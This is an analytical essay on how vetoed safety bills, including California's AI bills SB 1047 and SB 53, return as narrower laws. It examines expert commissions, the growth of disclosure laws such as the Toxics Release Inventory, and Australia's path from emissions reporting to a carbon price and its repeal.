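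Official lists don't settle how often defeated safety bills return. The U.S. Senate (2001) publishes a record of vetoes that notes when Congress later enacted similar provisions. It has such notes for several of Clinton's vetoes, including his December 1995 veto of a bill funding veterans' services and housing. But Congress has to fund the government, so spending bills nearly always come back, and counting them would greatly overstate how often safety bills return.

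### Governors veto for different reasons

Presidents veto most when the other party runs Congress. Cameron counted about 3.5 significant vetoes per two-year Congress when one party held both the presidency and Congress, and more than 12 when control was divided. But in the 2025–2026 state sessions, the two highest veto rates were in states where Democrats controlled both the governorship and the legislature. MultiState found that Colorado's governor vetoed 7.98% of bills introduced and California's 3.31%, against a national average of 0.4%.

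Many of these vetoes have little to do with how strict a law should be. CalMatters cites an analysis of Newsom's 2024 vetoes that attributed 30% to cost, 27% to disagreement over policy and 22% to his view that a bill was unnecessary or intruded on other agencies or local governments. A sponsor can overcome an objection about cost by weakening the safety standard only if that also lowers the cost.

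The chance of an override also affects the bargaining. California's legislators last overrode a governor in 1979, so a sponsor there has to satisfy the governor or wait for the next governor. In Kentucky a simple majority can override a veto, and Republicans overrode nearly all of Governor Andy Beshear's, so they had no reason to offer a narrower bill.

The best state figure on returning bills comes from a CalMatters analysis, published by LAist, which found that at least 80 of the more than 2,000 bills introduced in one year resembled or copied bills that Newsom or an earlier governor had vetoed. Even if all 80 had come from Newsom's 189 vetoes in 2024, only 42% of those vetoed bills would have returned the next year. Some were older, so the true share was probably well below that. The figure also covers only reintroduction, which is easier than passing a bill.

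Defeated bills are much more likely to return when they have organised backers. The Teamsters union wanted human drivers aboard heavy self-driving trucks, and the Legislature passed bills to require them in 2023 and 2024. Newsom vetoed both, and a third bill on the subject followed in 2025. The backers seem to have been persisting with their demand more than bargaining over it.

Another of Wiener's bills is a closer comparison for SB 53. In 2024 he proposed licensing pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that negotiate drug prices between insurers and manufacturers. The bill passed the two houses 70–0 and 38–2, but Newsom vetoed it the day before he vetoed SB 1047, saying that he doubted licensing would lower prices and that the state needed more data. In 2025 he approved a licensing requirement as part of the budget, then signed a new bill by Wiener regulating how these companies charge.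 The drug-price deal therefore kept the central requirement of the vetoed bill, whereas SB 53 dropped the central requirement of SB 1047. This is probably partly because the drug bill had much broader support than SB 1047.

### What commissions are for

In *Blue Ribbons, Black Boxes* (2004), the political scientist Amy Zegart sorted presidential commissions by their intended audience. Agenda commissions try to win over the public, information commissions supply officials with facts and ideas, and political constellation commissions bring rival groups together to find terms they can all accept. Judging all three types by how many of their recommendations became law makes little sense, since an agenda commission may succeed by changing what people talk about.

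California's working group was mainly an information commission, set up to supply evidence rather than to negotiate a deal between Wiener and the companies. It may still have helped legislators bargain with the governor. In Cameron's model, legislators learn what an executive will accept only by provoking a veto. A report the governor commissioned gives them a clue without a veto, because he would find it awkward to reject a bill that follows it. Wiener added the disclosure duties to SB 53 three weeks after the final report.

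Commissions can turn against the politicians who appoint them, so The Wilson Quarterly (2011) rejects part of the common suspicion that they exist to show concern and delay a decision until the public loses interest. President Johnson set up the Kerner Commission after the urban riots of 1967. Its report blamed white institutions for the ghetto and sold more than two million copies, which embarrassed Johnson but, in the magazine's judgment, changed little policy. That judgment is a little harsh, because the commission called for a ban on housing discrimination and Congress passed one within weeks. But Martin Luther King was assassinated in between, and it is hard to separate the two influences.

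Delay explains little about what happened in California. The Legislature had finished its 2024 session before the veto, so Wiener could not have sent Newsom a new bill until 2025, and the working group reported early enough for that session.

Jordan Tama, who studies national security commissions, makes the strongest case for their influence. He argues in *Crises, Commissions, and Reform* that a disaster may create demand for change without agreement on what to do, and that a bipartisan panel can supply a proposal for legislators to unite behind. Using a new dataset, he found that commissions drove reform after crises surprisingly often. The finding covers only reforms of American government, which often merge or centralise agencies. A president may welcome such reforms because they strengthen his control. Rules that cost private companies money usually meet more organised opposition.

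Two well-known panels illustrate how a crisis can affect whether Congress acts on a commission's advice. Early in 2001, a commission under the former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman recommended a homeland security agency, but little happened until after the attacks of 11 September. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in 2002. The commission on those attacks, with five Republicans and five Democrats, issued a unanimous report in July 2004, and Congress reorganised the intelligence agencies that December. Hart and Rudman's advice came before most legislators felt they needed it, though it was not obviously worse.

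It also helps if the person who asked for the advice can act on it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Presidential Reform Commissions* (2024) contrasts Vice-President Al Gore's review of the federal government, which led to far-reaching reforms, with the Grace Commission under Reagan. Gore relied largely on civil servants and could have agencies carry out many of his proposals. The businessman Peter Grace relied on company executives, and many of his recommendations needed votes in Congress.

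California had no such crisis, but Newsom had asked for the report and could veto a bill based on it. This may explain why so much of the report's advice on disclosure became law, though its advice on outside verification did not.

### Four other AI bills

Virginia's HB 2094 would have required companies that build or use AI for decisions about jobs, loans or housing to take reasonable care against discrimination. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it on 24 March 2025, arguing that its rigid rules would burden smaller firms in particular and that existing laws already covered much of the harm. He did not appoint a commission to work out an alternative. Abigail Spanberger, a Democrat, replaced him in January 2026, the same month the legislature began its next regular session. Youngkin's departure removed the bill's main opponent, much as Clinton's election had done for family leave,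 so a successor bill would not have to be weaker.

California's AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children if the chatbots could foreseeably harm them, for example by encouraging self-harm. Newsom vetoed it on 13 October 2025 because he feared it might amount to a ban on minors using the technology. The same day, he signed SB 243, a narrower law on the same kind of product. It requires operators to make clear that a chatbot is not human where users might be misled, follow a protocol when someone expresses suicidal thoughts, and report yearly to the state from 2027. People injured by a violation can sue, which SB 53 does not allow. Newsom did not need a commission because legislators had sent him both a strong bill and a milder one.

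In January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that had backed the vetoed AB 1064, agreed to propose a joint ballot measure on children's safety. Voters decide ballot measures, so sponsors in California can bypass the governor as well as bargain with him.

Colorado reversed the usual order by enacting a law before its task force reported. Governor Jared Polis signed SB 24-205 in May 2024 despite reservations and urged legislators to revise it. The law was to impose a duty of care much like Virginia's from February 2026. The state task force reported in February 2025 and found agreement on some changes and deep disagreement on others. Legislators then postponed the law to June 2026. On 14 May 2026, before it took effect, they repealed it and replaced it with SB 26-189, with compliance due on 1 January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long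 Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026).

It is debatable whether the new law is a retreat. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes it as a shift in focus from the technology to what AI systems do to people. Either way, by December 2026, more than two and a half years after Polis signed the original law, no company had ever had to meet its duty of care. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general was still writing rules for the replacement, with a hearing on 26 October, and that enforcement was on hold after a lawsuit by the AI company xAI. A governor who signs a law and then asks for changes can get much the same result as one who vetoes it.

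Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, introduced by the government in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill, never reached a final vote. It would have made those responsible for "high-impact" systems assess and reduce their risks, with much of the detail left to later regulations. The bill expired on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau ended the parliamentary session. That September, a new government appointed a task force on AI strategy and gave it a month to consult. Its subjects ranged from research and investment to safety, so it was not a commission to repair the failed bill. A year after the bill expired, no successor had become law.

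| Bill | Fate | Expert body afterwards | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia HB 2094 | Vetoed March 2025 | None appointed with the veto | New governor, January 2026 |
| California AB 1064 | Vetoed October 2025 | None appointed with the veto | Narrower law signed the same day; ballot proposal, January 2026 |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Signed May 2024 | Task force, reported February 2025 | Postponed 2025; replaced May 2026 |
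| Canada's AI and Data Act | Expired January 2025 | Strategy task force, September 2025 | No successor law within a year |

### How typical California's path is

The weaker second bill is the most common part of California's story. Presidents and Congress have often agreed on a weaker bill after a veto, especially when the bill was important and the same president was still in office. The expert commission is less common. Bargaining can produce a narrower law without expert advice, as it did with AB 1064, and expert advice can come without a successor law, as it did in Canada. California's second bill also came unusually quickly, probably in large part because the sponsor stayed in office and the governor had explained his objections.

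None of this gives a general rate at which defeated bills lead to a commission and then a narrower law. Only three of the four bills in the table were defeated, since Colorado's became law. Even if none of the three led to that outcome, and they were a random sample of defeated AI bills, the true rate could plausibly be 60%, because three misses in a row would still happen about 6% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). They are also famous bills, not a random sample. SB 1047 can't count towards the rate, because its sequel is the reason for asking.

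The presidential data are larger, but they mix safety rules with taxes, abortion and spending, so they don't show how often safety bills return. To calculate a usable rate for AI, researchers would need to list every defeated bill that contained a binding requirement before checking what happened next. They would also need to track each bill for the same number of years, including at least one change of governor, or they would miss laws like family leave.

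## Which disclosure laws grow after they pass?

A sponsor who settles for a weaker law may still win if that law grows. Most of the narrower laws that follow a defeated bill work by disclosure. The fullest study of how such laws change is *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007), which traces eighteen disclosure policies, fifteen of them American. It finds that such policies were more likely to weaken over time than to improve, and examines what the exceptions had in common.

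The book's fifth chapter, *What Makes Transparency Sustainable?*, answers this question. It calls a disclosure policy "sustainable" if, over time, it covers more of the problem, its information becomes more accurate, and more people use that information. This overlaps with growth, but a legislature can extend a reporting law even if hardly anyone reads the reports. Use can also rise without any change in the law, for instance when records that people once had to request by post go online.

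### Why decay is the normal course

The argument starts from the political scientist James Q. Wilson's point that opponents organise easily when a rule costs a few people a lot and helps many people a little. Suppose 50 factories must each spend $1 million a year on pollution reports, and ten million neighbours each gain $10 a year from cleaner air. The reports cost $50 million and bring $100 million in benefits, so they are worth having. But every factory can afford a lobbyist to oppose them, and few neighbours will give up an afternoon to defend them for $10.

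Disclosure laws usually pass only because a disaster or scandal briefly gets the public's attention. Even then, the affected firms influence the text. When Congress required nutrition labels on food in 1990, it exempted restaurants, fast food, fresh meat and delicatessen items, which together with dietary supplements made up nearly half of consumer spending on food. The firms stay organised after the scandal leaves the news, when most of the public has lost interest.

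The law requiring American trade unions to report their finances is the clearest example of a disclosure law that decayed. Congress passed it in 1959 after hearings on corruption. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2002) reports that the law covered about 13 million union members in 1997, but the Labor Department received only 8,000 requests for reports that year, many of them probably from academics and businesses. Until 2000, a member had to visit a government reading room or pay by the page for a form that often ran to more than a hundred pages. Few unions had an internal opposition strong enough to demand improvements.

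### What makes some laws grow

Disclosure laws can grow because some of the firms they cover gain from stricter rules. Tighter rules do little harm to a company that already reports well but may do much more to its rivals. In 2002 Coca-Cola announced that it would count executives' stock options as an expense, which lowered its reported profit but appealed to investors who no longer trusted company accounts. It then had a reason to want other companies to do the same. Large food companies pushed to extend nutrition labels to exempt sellers, and some AI companies have asked for rules on their own industry. Firms usually see these gains only after they have built the systems and skills for reporting, so a law may have to survive several years of united opposition before any of the companies it covers support it.

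Users can also organise, usually through a group that already exists for another purpose. Pension funds press for better company accounts because they invest for millions of people, and environmental groups turn pollution data into maps and rankings. Besides giving users political influence, an organisation can work out what a technical report means once for all its members. Too few people do this on their own because they rarely count the benefit to others.

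A new crisis can strengthen a disclosure law within months after years of lobbying have failed. American rules on company accounts date from 1933 and 1934, and most of their improvements followed a collapse or scandal. After a wave of mergers in the 1960s ended in falling share prices, Congress required bidders to disclose takeover offers for more than 10% of a company's stock, and two years later it lowered the threshold to 5%. The failure of the energy trader Enron in 2001 led to another round of improvements. But crises alone don't explain this growth, because unions had scandals too, and their disclosure rules did not keep improving. Investors also had large institutions ready to use each crisis to press for better rules.

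### The chart of fifteen policies

Fung, Graham and Weil chart two of these forces, support from disclosers and support from users. The vertical axis is how much the organisations that must disclose benefit from doing so, and the horizontal axis is how strongly user groups champion the policy. The chart has four groups, and the chapter explains the position of six policies.

| Prospects | Disclosers who benefit | User groups | Policies placed there | Expected course |
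|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Many | Strong | Nutrition labels; banks' mortgage lending; addresses of released sex offenders | Reliable improvement |
| Moderate | Few | Strong | Campaign contributions | Advances and retreats as politics changes |
| Low | Many | Weak | Hospital errors, briefly, after an expert report in 1999 | Unlikely to last |
| Lowest | Few | Weak | Union finances | Neglect and gradual erosion |

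The other nine policies on the chart cover company finances, school performance, toxic releases, workplace hazards, plant closings and mass layoffs, restaurant hygiene, car rollovers, terrorism threats and contaminants in drinking water. Disclosure of company finances and school performance improved in all three ways. Terrorism alerts became somewhat more accurate, but most people still ignored them. In 2006, drinking water reports looked unlikely to last.

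The placement of each policy rests mainly on the case histories and the authors' judgment. The axes have no units, and the chapter gives no rule for scoring a policy and acknowledges that consistent measures are hard to find across different subjects. The 2002 paper called its table of improvements a qualitative assessment. That approach is reasonable for fifteen cases, but it makes the theory hard to test, because anyone who knows that a law grew will probably look harder for allies who helped it and find them.

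Some of the book's cases also fit the chart badly. Nutrition labels belong to the group that should improve reliably, yet Congress loosened the rules for dietary supplements in 1994. Labels also did not have to list trans fats, the most harmful kind of fat, until 2006, although scientists had known of the danger since the 1970s. School report cards improved on every measure even though, according to the chapter, the parents who use them are scattered and poorly organised.

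Other laws grew in ways the theory mostly leaves out. In 1983 the Reagan administration required only manufacturers to tell workers about hazardous chemicals. Unions and the consumer group Public Citizen objected, and court rulings in 1985 and 1987 extended the duty to every industry where workers might be exposed. Opponents of the organisations that must disclose can also want a stricter law, as much as the people who use the information do. In 2003 the Bush administration expanded the rule on union finances to require more detail and cover smaller unions. Non-union businesses supported the change, while some long-time campaigners for more openness in unions opposed it.

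Fung and colleagues also chose prominent policies. Forgotten rules probably did worse than famous ones, so their view that decay is normal may, if anything, be too optimistic. The theory is useful for working out whom to look for. A fairer test is to follow a law for the twenty years after they published.

### Factory pollution reports

In December 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people and injured more than 100,000. Congress responded in 1986 with a law on planning for chemical accidents. A small provision in the law required factories to report the toxic chemicals they release. The reports go into a public database called the Toxics Release Inventory.

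The first version covered only manufacturers that made or used large quantities of chemicals on a set list. They reported the pounds of each chemical that each factory released into air, water or land, but not how much of it they used or how dangerous it was. They could estimate the figures and change their method without notice. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had to run the database, saw it as burdensome paperwork.

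| Date | Who acted | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Congress | Factories also report total toxic waste and recycling |
| 1990s | Clinton administration | More chemicals; lower reporting thresholds for the most hazardous; power plants, mines and federal facilities covered |
| 2006 | Bush administration | More factories may file a short form without quantities |
| 2009 | Congress | The old limits on the short form return |
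| 2019 | Congress | Some PFAS added at once, and others automatically each year |

By 2002 the list of chemicals had more than doubled. The 2002 paper attributes this to the Clinton administration's priorities, to strong environmental groups, and to the web, which let people search by factory or neighbourhood. Companies that had already cut their pollution also pushed successfully to bring exempt industries into the system. Brookings' *Is Sunshine the Best Disinfectant?* notes that New Jersey, Massachusetts, California and other states created broader systems than the federal one.

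The 2006 cut began as a larger proposal. The EPA wanted to relieve nearly 4,000 companies of detailed reporting and suggested collecting reports only every other year. The final rule kept annual reports but let more factories use the short form, which names a chemical without giving the amount released. Previously, a factory could use that form only if its yearly waste of the chemical was no more than 500 pounds. The rule raised the limit to 5,000 pounds, of which the factory could release up to 2,000 into the environment. Congress reversed the change in a spending law in March 2009, after Democrats had won control of both Congress and the White House.

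This pattern supports the theory. In 2002, before the cut and its reversal, Fung and colleagues described the politics of the inventory as a struggle between environmental and business groups and expected any further improvement to be intermittent. They were right, although a forecast of ups and downs was likely to come true over twenty years. They also said improvement would depend on crises or on politicians who made it a priority, and the changes of 2006 and 2009 closely followed party control.

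PFAS are a large family of synthetic chemicals known as "forever chemicals" because they break down so slowly. Congress added some of them to the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) through the annual defence bill, signed on 20 December 2019. EPA's *Addition of Certain PFAS to the TRI* explains that others join the list automatically on 1 January after certain events, such as the agency settling how toxic a chemical is. Seven were added this way for 2024, nine for 2025 and one for 2026, and Borst (2025), in *EPA adds ‘forever chemical’ to toxics reporting database*, gives the resulting total as 206. EPA published the rule that put the latest one into the regulations, *Implementing Statutory Addition of Certain Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances*, on 27 February 2026.

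Automatic additions let a law grow without its supporters having to win another fight. Congress wrote them into the statute, so the list kept growing under an administration that had little interest in expanding it. SB 53 has no such mechanism.

Automatic growth has limits. Factories must report a listed PFAS once they handle 100 pounds of it in a year, and Congress told the EPA to decide within five years whether to change that threshold. In December 2024 the EPA kept it, citing too little data, but acknowledged that the small number of reports might mean the threshold was too high. A high threshold can therefore cause the lack of data used to justify keeping it. The EPA had already removed one cause of the shortage, an exemption for products containing only small concentrations of the chemicals. It plans to review the threshold again after five years of reports under the stricter rule.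 The first of those reports were due in July 2025, so the review will come in 2029 at the earliest.

Additions that need an ordinary rule are moving more slowly. In October 2024 the EPA proposed adding 16 individual PFAS and 15 categories covering more than 100 others. *Federal PFAS regulation*, a review of 2025 by the law firm BCLP, found that the agency was still evaluating comments.

In 2026, more industries report more chemicals than in 1986, and the cuts of 2006 have been reversed. But the reports still give the pounds of each chemical rather than the danger it poses, so residents need other information to interpret them. *The EPA's data on cancer risk from air pollution has gone dark* (Mulkey, 2026) reports that the agency's cancer-risk estimates, which communities had relied on for decades, were missing this year. An administration can make pollution data less useful without changing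 the reporting law if it stops publishing the information that helps people understand the data.

The inventory has grown much less on the other two points, checking reports and penalizing those who fail to comply. Factories that didn't report already faced high penalties, but in 2002 nobody systematically audited the figures companies sent in. The law also hasn't gained a limit on releases, the step that campaigners later hoped greenhouse gas reporting would lead to.

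### Did the reports reduce pollution?

EPA figures show that the releases factories reported fell by about half between 1988 and 1999. The 2002 paper gives the fall as 45.5%, although its totals, 3.2 billion pounds and 1.5 billion, imply 53%.

Publicity probably caused some of the reduction in releases. Monsanto and 3M promised dramatic cuts when the reports first became public, and journalists and local groups ranked factories by their totals. Investors also reacted, at least initially, and measurably affected the companies' value. No law had required these companies to cut their total releases of the listed chemicals, so embarrassment is the most natural explanation for such quick promises.

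It is much harder to say how much of the fall is real. Companies estimated their own releases, and a factory could report less by changing its estimation formula. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004), a later paper with the same main title, accepts that reporting led manufacturers to cut their releases overall, but adds that some made only "paper" changes and others may have switched to unlisted chemicals that could be more toxic. Counting pounds can mislead even when companies report honestly. A factory that replaces 10,000 pounds of a mild solvent with 500 pounds of a far more poisonous one will report a 95% reduction.

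Ordinary regulation is the main rival explanation for the drop. Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990 and required new limits on toxic air pollutants, so some factories would have cut their releases anyway. Regulators also used the reports to choose which plants to inspect, so part of the effect of disclosure came through enforcement of other laws. Isolating the effect of reporting would require national figures from factories that didn't have to report, or from before reporting began. Neither existed, because the law covered manufacturers everywhere at once and nobody had collected such figures before. The most defensible conclusion is that reporting caused a reduction of unknown size, probably well short of the full 50%.

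### Car rollovers, from a dropped standard to a new one

The history of rollover rules is closer to California's. A government agency dropped a binding requirement, experts studied the subject, and a disclosure law followed. With rollovers, a binding standard also came later.

Rollovers made up less than 4% of American car accidents around 2000 but about a third of driver and passenger deaths. Sport utility vehicles (SUVs) are especially at risk because they are tall, and rollovers accounted for 61% of deaths in SUVs, compared with 22% in ordinary cars. Regulators had set standards for front and side crashes but none for rollovers, and the car industry had successfully opposed one for two decades. In 1994 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal agency for car safety, stopped work on a minimum stability standard. A strict standard would have forced manufacturers to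 redesign many light trucks and SUVs. The agency turned instead to the idea of informing buyers.

Congress then sent the question to the National Academies, which advise the government on science. Their first study, in 1996, looked at how to give car buyers useful safety information in general. Little changed until 2000, when a series of fatal SUV crashes, many involving Firestone tires that came apart, became national news. That year Congress passed the TREAD Act, which required the government to publish rollover ratings for new models, and the first ratings appeared in 2001. Five stars meant at most a 10% chance of rolling over in a single-vehicle crash, and one star meant a chance of 40% or more.

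The agency based the first ratings on a ratio, half the distance between the left and right wheels divided by the height of the vehicle's centre of gravity. A car with wheels 60 inches apart and a centre of gravity 21 inches high scores 30/21, or about 1.43. An SUV of the same width with a centre of gravity 28 inches high scores 30/28, or about 1.07, and tips much more easily. Congress had already asked for a road test to replace ratings based only on this calculation, and had told the agency to consider the National Academies' advice. The Academies' second study, in 2002, found the ratio useful but recommended adding driving tests. In 2004 the agency began combining the two. In 2005 Congress required dealers' price stickers to show the ratings.

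The ratings became more accurate and more widely used. The government did the testing itself, so buyers didn't have to trust the manufacturers' figures, but it never had the budget to test every model. The only penalty for a poor rating was lost sales.

In the same year Congress ordered regulators to issue a binding standard to reduce rollovers. The agency responded in 2007 by requiring all new cars and light trucks to have electronic stability control by the 2012 model year. The system brakes individual wheels to bring a skidding vehicle back on course, which prevents many of the slides that end in a rollover.

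### Did the ratings lead to the standard?

Fung and colleagues believe that the ratings encouraged carmakers to introduce stabilising technology sooner, and that companies that had already fitted it had less reason to oppose a rule requiring it. This mechanism is plausible. If it were common, it would matter a great deal for narrower laws, because disclosure would be preparing companies for the requirement they had defeated.

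Electronic stability control could not earn a carmaker an extra star under the original rollover formula, because it changes neither a vehicle's width nor the height of its centre of gravity. The driving test could reward it from 2004, only a year before Congress acted. The ratings may still have encouraged the technology indirectly, by making buyers ask about rollovers and giving salespeople a reason to mention it. They more clearly encouraged shapes that were less likely to roll over. Five years after the ratings became law, only one model had as few as two stars, while 24 had four. The Government Accountability Office concluded that the ratings had succeeded in encouraging safer vehicles.

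The crashes of 2000 may also have caused both the ratings and the standard. Rollover deaths in light trucks, including SUVs, rose by 43% between 1991 and 2001, which gave legislators reason to act even without the ratings. Meanwhile, the technology was becoming cheaper, and safety researchers were finding that it prevented many crashes. The European Union later required it in new cars without having had a rollover rating like the American one, which suggests that ratings were not necessary, but the comparison is imperfect because European regulators already had the American example.

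The standard that the agency dropped in 1994 would have limited how top-heavy a vehicle could be. The 2007 rule instead required sensors and software and did not restrict a vehicle's shape, so carmakers could go on selling tall SUVs, which were very profitable. The new rule was probably better value, because it used technology that had not been ready in 1994. But the industry never had to accept the limit it had opposed for two decades.

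The ratings probably helped a little, but the crisis and the new technology probably mattered more. Still, the case is evidence against assuming that a disclosure law will prevent a binding one. The stability control rule came only seven years after the TREAD Act, and the disclosure law does not seem to have delayed it.

### How a law can build or erode its own support

Once a policy is in force, it can change the politics around it, an effect political scientists call policy feedback. A law that pays people a benefit gives them a reason to defend it. Although a disclosure law pays no benefit, it can give campaigners facts that may help them gain members, newspaper coverage and a place in negotiations.

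In research on disclosure, the best example of a law that grew after it passed is the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975, which made banks publish where they lent. Community groups suspected banks of refusing loans in poor and minority neighbourhoods. Congress passed the act by 47 votes to 45 in the Senate and 177 to 147 in the House. The act was weak because it required banks to report only the number and value of their loans in each area, not the race of the borrowers or the applications they rejected.

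Two years later, Congress passed the Community Reinvestment Act, which required banks to serve the credit needs of the places where they did business and let regulators consider a bank's record when it wanted to merge. Fung, Graham and colleagues (2005) write in *From Food to Finance* that Congress acted after early data suggested discrimination. The data can have been only part of the reason, because they showed lending by neighbourhood, not by applicant, and the groups behind both laws had been documenting banks' retreat since the 1960s.

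The law clearly strengthened the community groups that had helped to write it, though this is easier to see in later years. The groups used the reports to embarrass banks and negotiate with them. In 1989 they used the rescue of failing savings banks to win a much stronger disclosure law, which added the race, sex and income of applicants and the loans that banks refused. The same year, the Federal Reserve blocked a merger because the bank had not met its obligations to the community. Banks committed $8.8 billion to community agreements between 1977 and 1991, and more than $1.09 trillion from 1992 to 2000. Many mergers took place in the later period, which gave campaigners more chances to bargain, and the figures are for commitments rather than loans made. Some banks found the new lending profitable and occasionally supported the disclosure rules in public.

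Feedback can also weaken the demand for a stronger law, as voluntary company programmes did in the experiments by Malhotra, Monin and Tomz. The American Prospect's review of *Full Disclosure* also warns that disclosure can take the place of effective action. The experimental and mortgage results may both be right, since the experiments measured attitudes over a short time and the mortgage case covers 25 years of actual politics. People who hear that a problem is being dealt with may quickly lose interest, while the few who work with the reports every year gain expertise and allies.

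Much then depends on whether those few can act on what they learn. Community groups could take lending data to a regulator with the power to stop a merger. Union members who found something odd in their leaders' accounts could challenge the leaders through federally protected procedures, but largely on their own, and for 40 years hardly any members asked for the forms.

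## Did monitoring laws for emissions and soil lead to binding limits?

Few governments limited greenhouse gases when they began collecting data on them, though some presented the data as preparation for a limit. Australia, California and the United States Congress all set up emissions reporting between 2000 and 2007. California and Australia later imposed limits, but Australia repealed its main one after two years. Congress never passed a general limit. The European Union gave up on a soil bill with firmer duties than the monitoring law it passed 11 years later.

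### Why an easy first step might help

Research on policy sequencing, including work by Pahle, Flachsland and colleagues, examines how early policies can lower the barriers to strict climate laws. Such laws are expensive, some industries lose heavily from them, governments may lack the staff and systems to run them, and each country fears that others will do nothing. German subsidies for wind and solar power, for example, made the equipment cheaper and created companies with an interest in further climate policy. A reporting law mostly helps governments build the staff and systems they need to run stricter laws.

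Emissions trading depends heavily on those systems. The government caps total emissions, issues one permit for each tonne allowed, and requires each company to hand in a permit for every tonne it emits. Companies that can cut emissions cheaply sell their spare permits to those that can't. The World Resources Institute guide *Bottom Line on GHG Emissions Registries* explains that regulators need a register of emissions to enforce the cap and share out permits, and that traders need it to trust the market. If a permit costs $20, a plant that emits 100,000 tonnes a year and hides a tenth of them saves $200,000.

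The EU learned the value of good emissions figures after its trading scheme opened in 2005. Governments had handed out permits largely on the basis of estimates. The first verified figures, in spring 2006, showed that companies had received about 4% more permits than they needed, and the permit price fell by more than half within weeks.

A register does much less to overcome opposition, and better data may not rescue a bill that too few legislators want. Cases where a government planned to move from reporting to a limit and then lost the vote are therefore a better test of whether monitoring leads to binding limits than the successes are.

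### Australia's limit failed, passed and was repealed

John Howard, Australia's conservative prime minister, had refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emissions targets for rich countries. In December 2006, with an election a year away, he asked a task group of senior officials and business executives to design an emissions trading system, and told them to preserve the advantages Australia drew from its fossil fuels and uranium. At the end of May 2007, they recommended a national scheme by 2012.

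The states were already pressing for reporting. According to Sustainability Matters' *Greenhouse emissions reporting*, they agreed on 12 April 2007 to collect the figures themselves from July 2008 if the federal government did not legislate in time. The next day, the federal and state governments jointly decided to streamline companies' reporting. The Australian Parliament's *The National Greenhouse and Energy Reporting Bill inquiry* (2007) traces the bill to that decision and describes the bill as a foundation for the trading system that Howard announced on 17 July. Companies had a reason unrelated to climate to accept the bill, because one national system would replace several overlapping ones.

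Australia's *National Greenhouse and Energy Reporting Act 2007* received assent on 28 September. Its first stated aim was to underpin a future emissions trading scheme. The Act covered single sites that emitted at least 25,000 tonnes a year, and corporate groups above a threshold that fell in steps from 125,000 tonnes to 50,000. Like the automatic additions to the American toxics list, the falling threshold extended the law's coverage without another vote.

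Howard lost the election that November, and Labor's Kevin Rudd became prime minister. Both main parties had promised emissions trading. While Labor was in opposition, Rudd and the state premiers had commissioned a second expert report from the economist Ross Garnaut, who recommended a trading scheme in September 2008. Rudd's bill would have covered about 75% of national emissions and cut them to 5% below 2000 levels by 2020, or further if other countries acted.

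The Senate rejected the bill 42 to 30 on 13 August 2009. Labor then negotiated changes with the opposition leader, Malcolm Turnbull, but on 1 December Turnbull's party replaced him, by one vote, with Tony Abbott, who opposed the scheme. The next day the Senate voted the bill down again, 41 to 33. The five Greens senators voted against it because they thought the target was too low and the free permits for polluters were too generous. If they had supported it and no other votes had changed, it would have passed 38 to 36.

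Companies had filed their first reports under the 2007 act only at the end of October, about five weeks before that vote. The bill fell a few votes short in the Senate, and the reports could not have changed that.

The August 2010 election left Labor without a majority, so Rudd's successor, Julia Gillard, needed the Greens and several independents to govern. She had promised during the campaign that no government she led would bring in a carbon tax. In September she set up the Multi-Party Climate Change Committee of Labor, Greens and independent members of parliament, with Garnaut among its expert advisers. Members had to accept beforehand that Australia needed a carbon price, and the conservative opposition declined to join. Zegart would probably have classed it as a political constellation commission, although its members already had enough votes to pass a law.

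The resulting law passed the Senate in November 2011 and took effect on 1 July 2012. It required about 350 large emitters to pay A$23 per tonne emitted, with trading at a market price to follow in 2015. The law covered about 60% of emissions, less than Rudd's bill would have, but Rudd had planned to charge only A$10 in the first year. Labor could return with a higher price because it no longer needed conservative votes and relied instead on the Greens, who had blocked the earlier bill for being too weak.

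The price relied on the reporting act. It applied mainly to sites above the same 25,000-tonne threshold, and companies calculated what they owed from the figures they already had to report.

### What survived the repeal

Abbott won the 2013 election after promising to abolish the carbon tax, and the Senate approved the repeal on 17 July 2014 by 39 votes to 32. Much of the administrative system that supported the carbon price remained.

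| Part | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Price on emissions | Repealed from 1 July 2014 | Abbott's best-known election promise |
| Reporting act | Kept | Older than the price, and other policies used its data |
| Clean Energy Regulator, which collected both the reports and the payments | Kept | Also ran the renewable energy scheme and Abbott's own climate programme |
| Climate Change Authority, an advisory body | Kept, with a much smaller staff | Minor-party senators would not abolish it |
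| Clean Energy Finance Corporation, a public lender | Kept | Minor-party senators would not abolish it |
| Tax cuts and pension rises of 2012, meant to offset the price | Kept | Abbott had promised voters they would keep them |

The senators who saved the authority and the lender belonged to mining businessman Clive Palmer's small party, whose votes Abbott needed for the repeal. The reporting act did not need their protection. The Climate Change Authority's *Review of the National Greenhouse and Energy Reporting Legislation* lists federal, state and territory programmes that use data collected under the act, and Australia needed emissions figures for its international reports. Conservatives could also hardly campaign against the act as a Labor tax, because Howard's government had passed it.

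Later in 2014, the Australian Parliament amended the reporting act to add the Abbott government's own limit on emissions. The government had decided to pay companies to cut emissions through a A$2.55 billion fund, and it wanted to stop increases elsewhere from cancelling those cuts. The limit, called the Safeguard Mechanism, began on 1 July 2016. Each site that emitted more than 100,000 tonnes a year received a baseline, and its owner had to buy credits for any emissions above it. The Clean Energy Regulator usually set the baseline at the site's highest emissions between 2009–10 and 2013–14. It could do this for about 200 sites because it already had five years of their reports.

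These limits restrained hardly any sites. A site could emit as much each year as it had in its highest-emitting year, and its owner could apply for a higher baseline. Total emissions from the covered sites rose slightly over the next six years.

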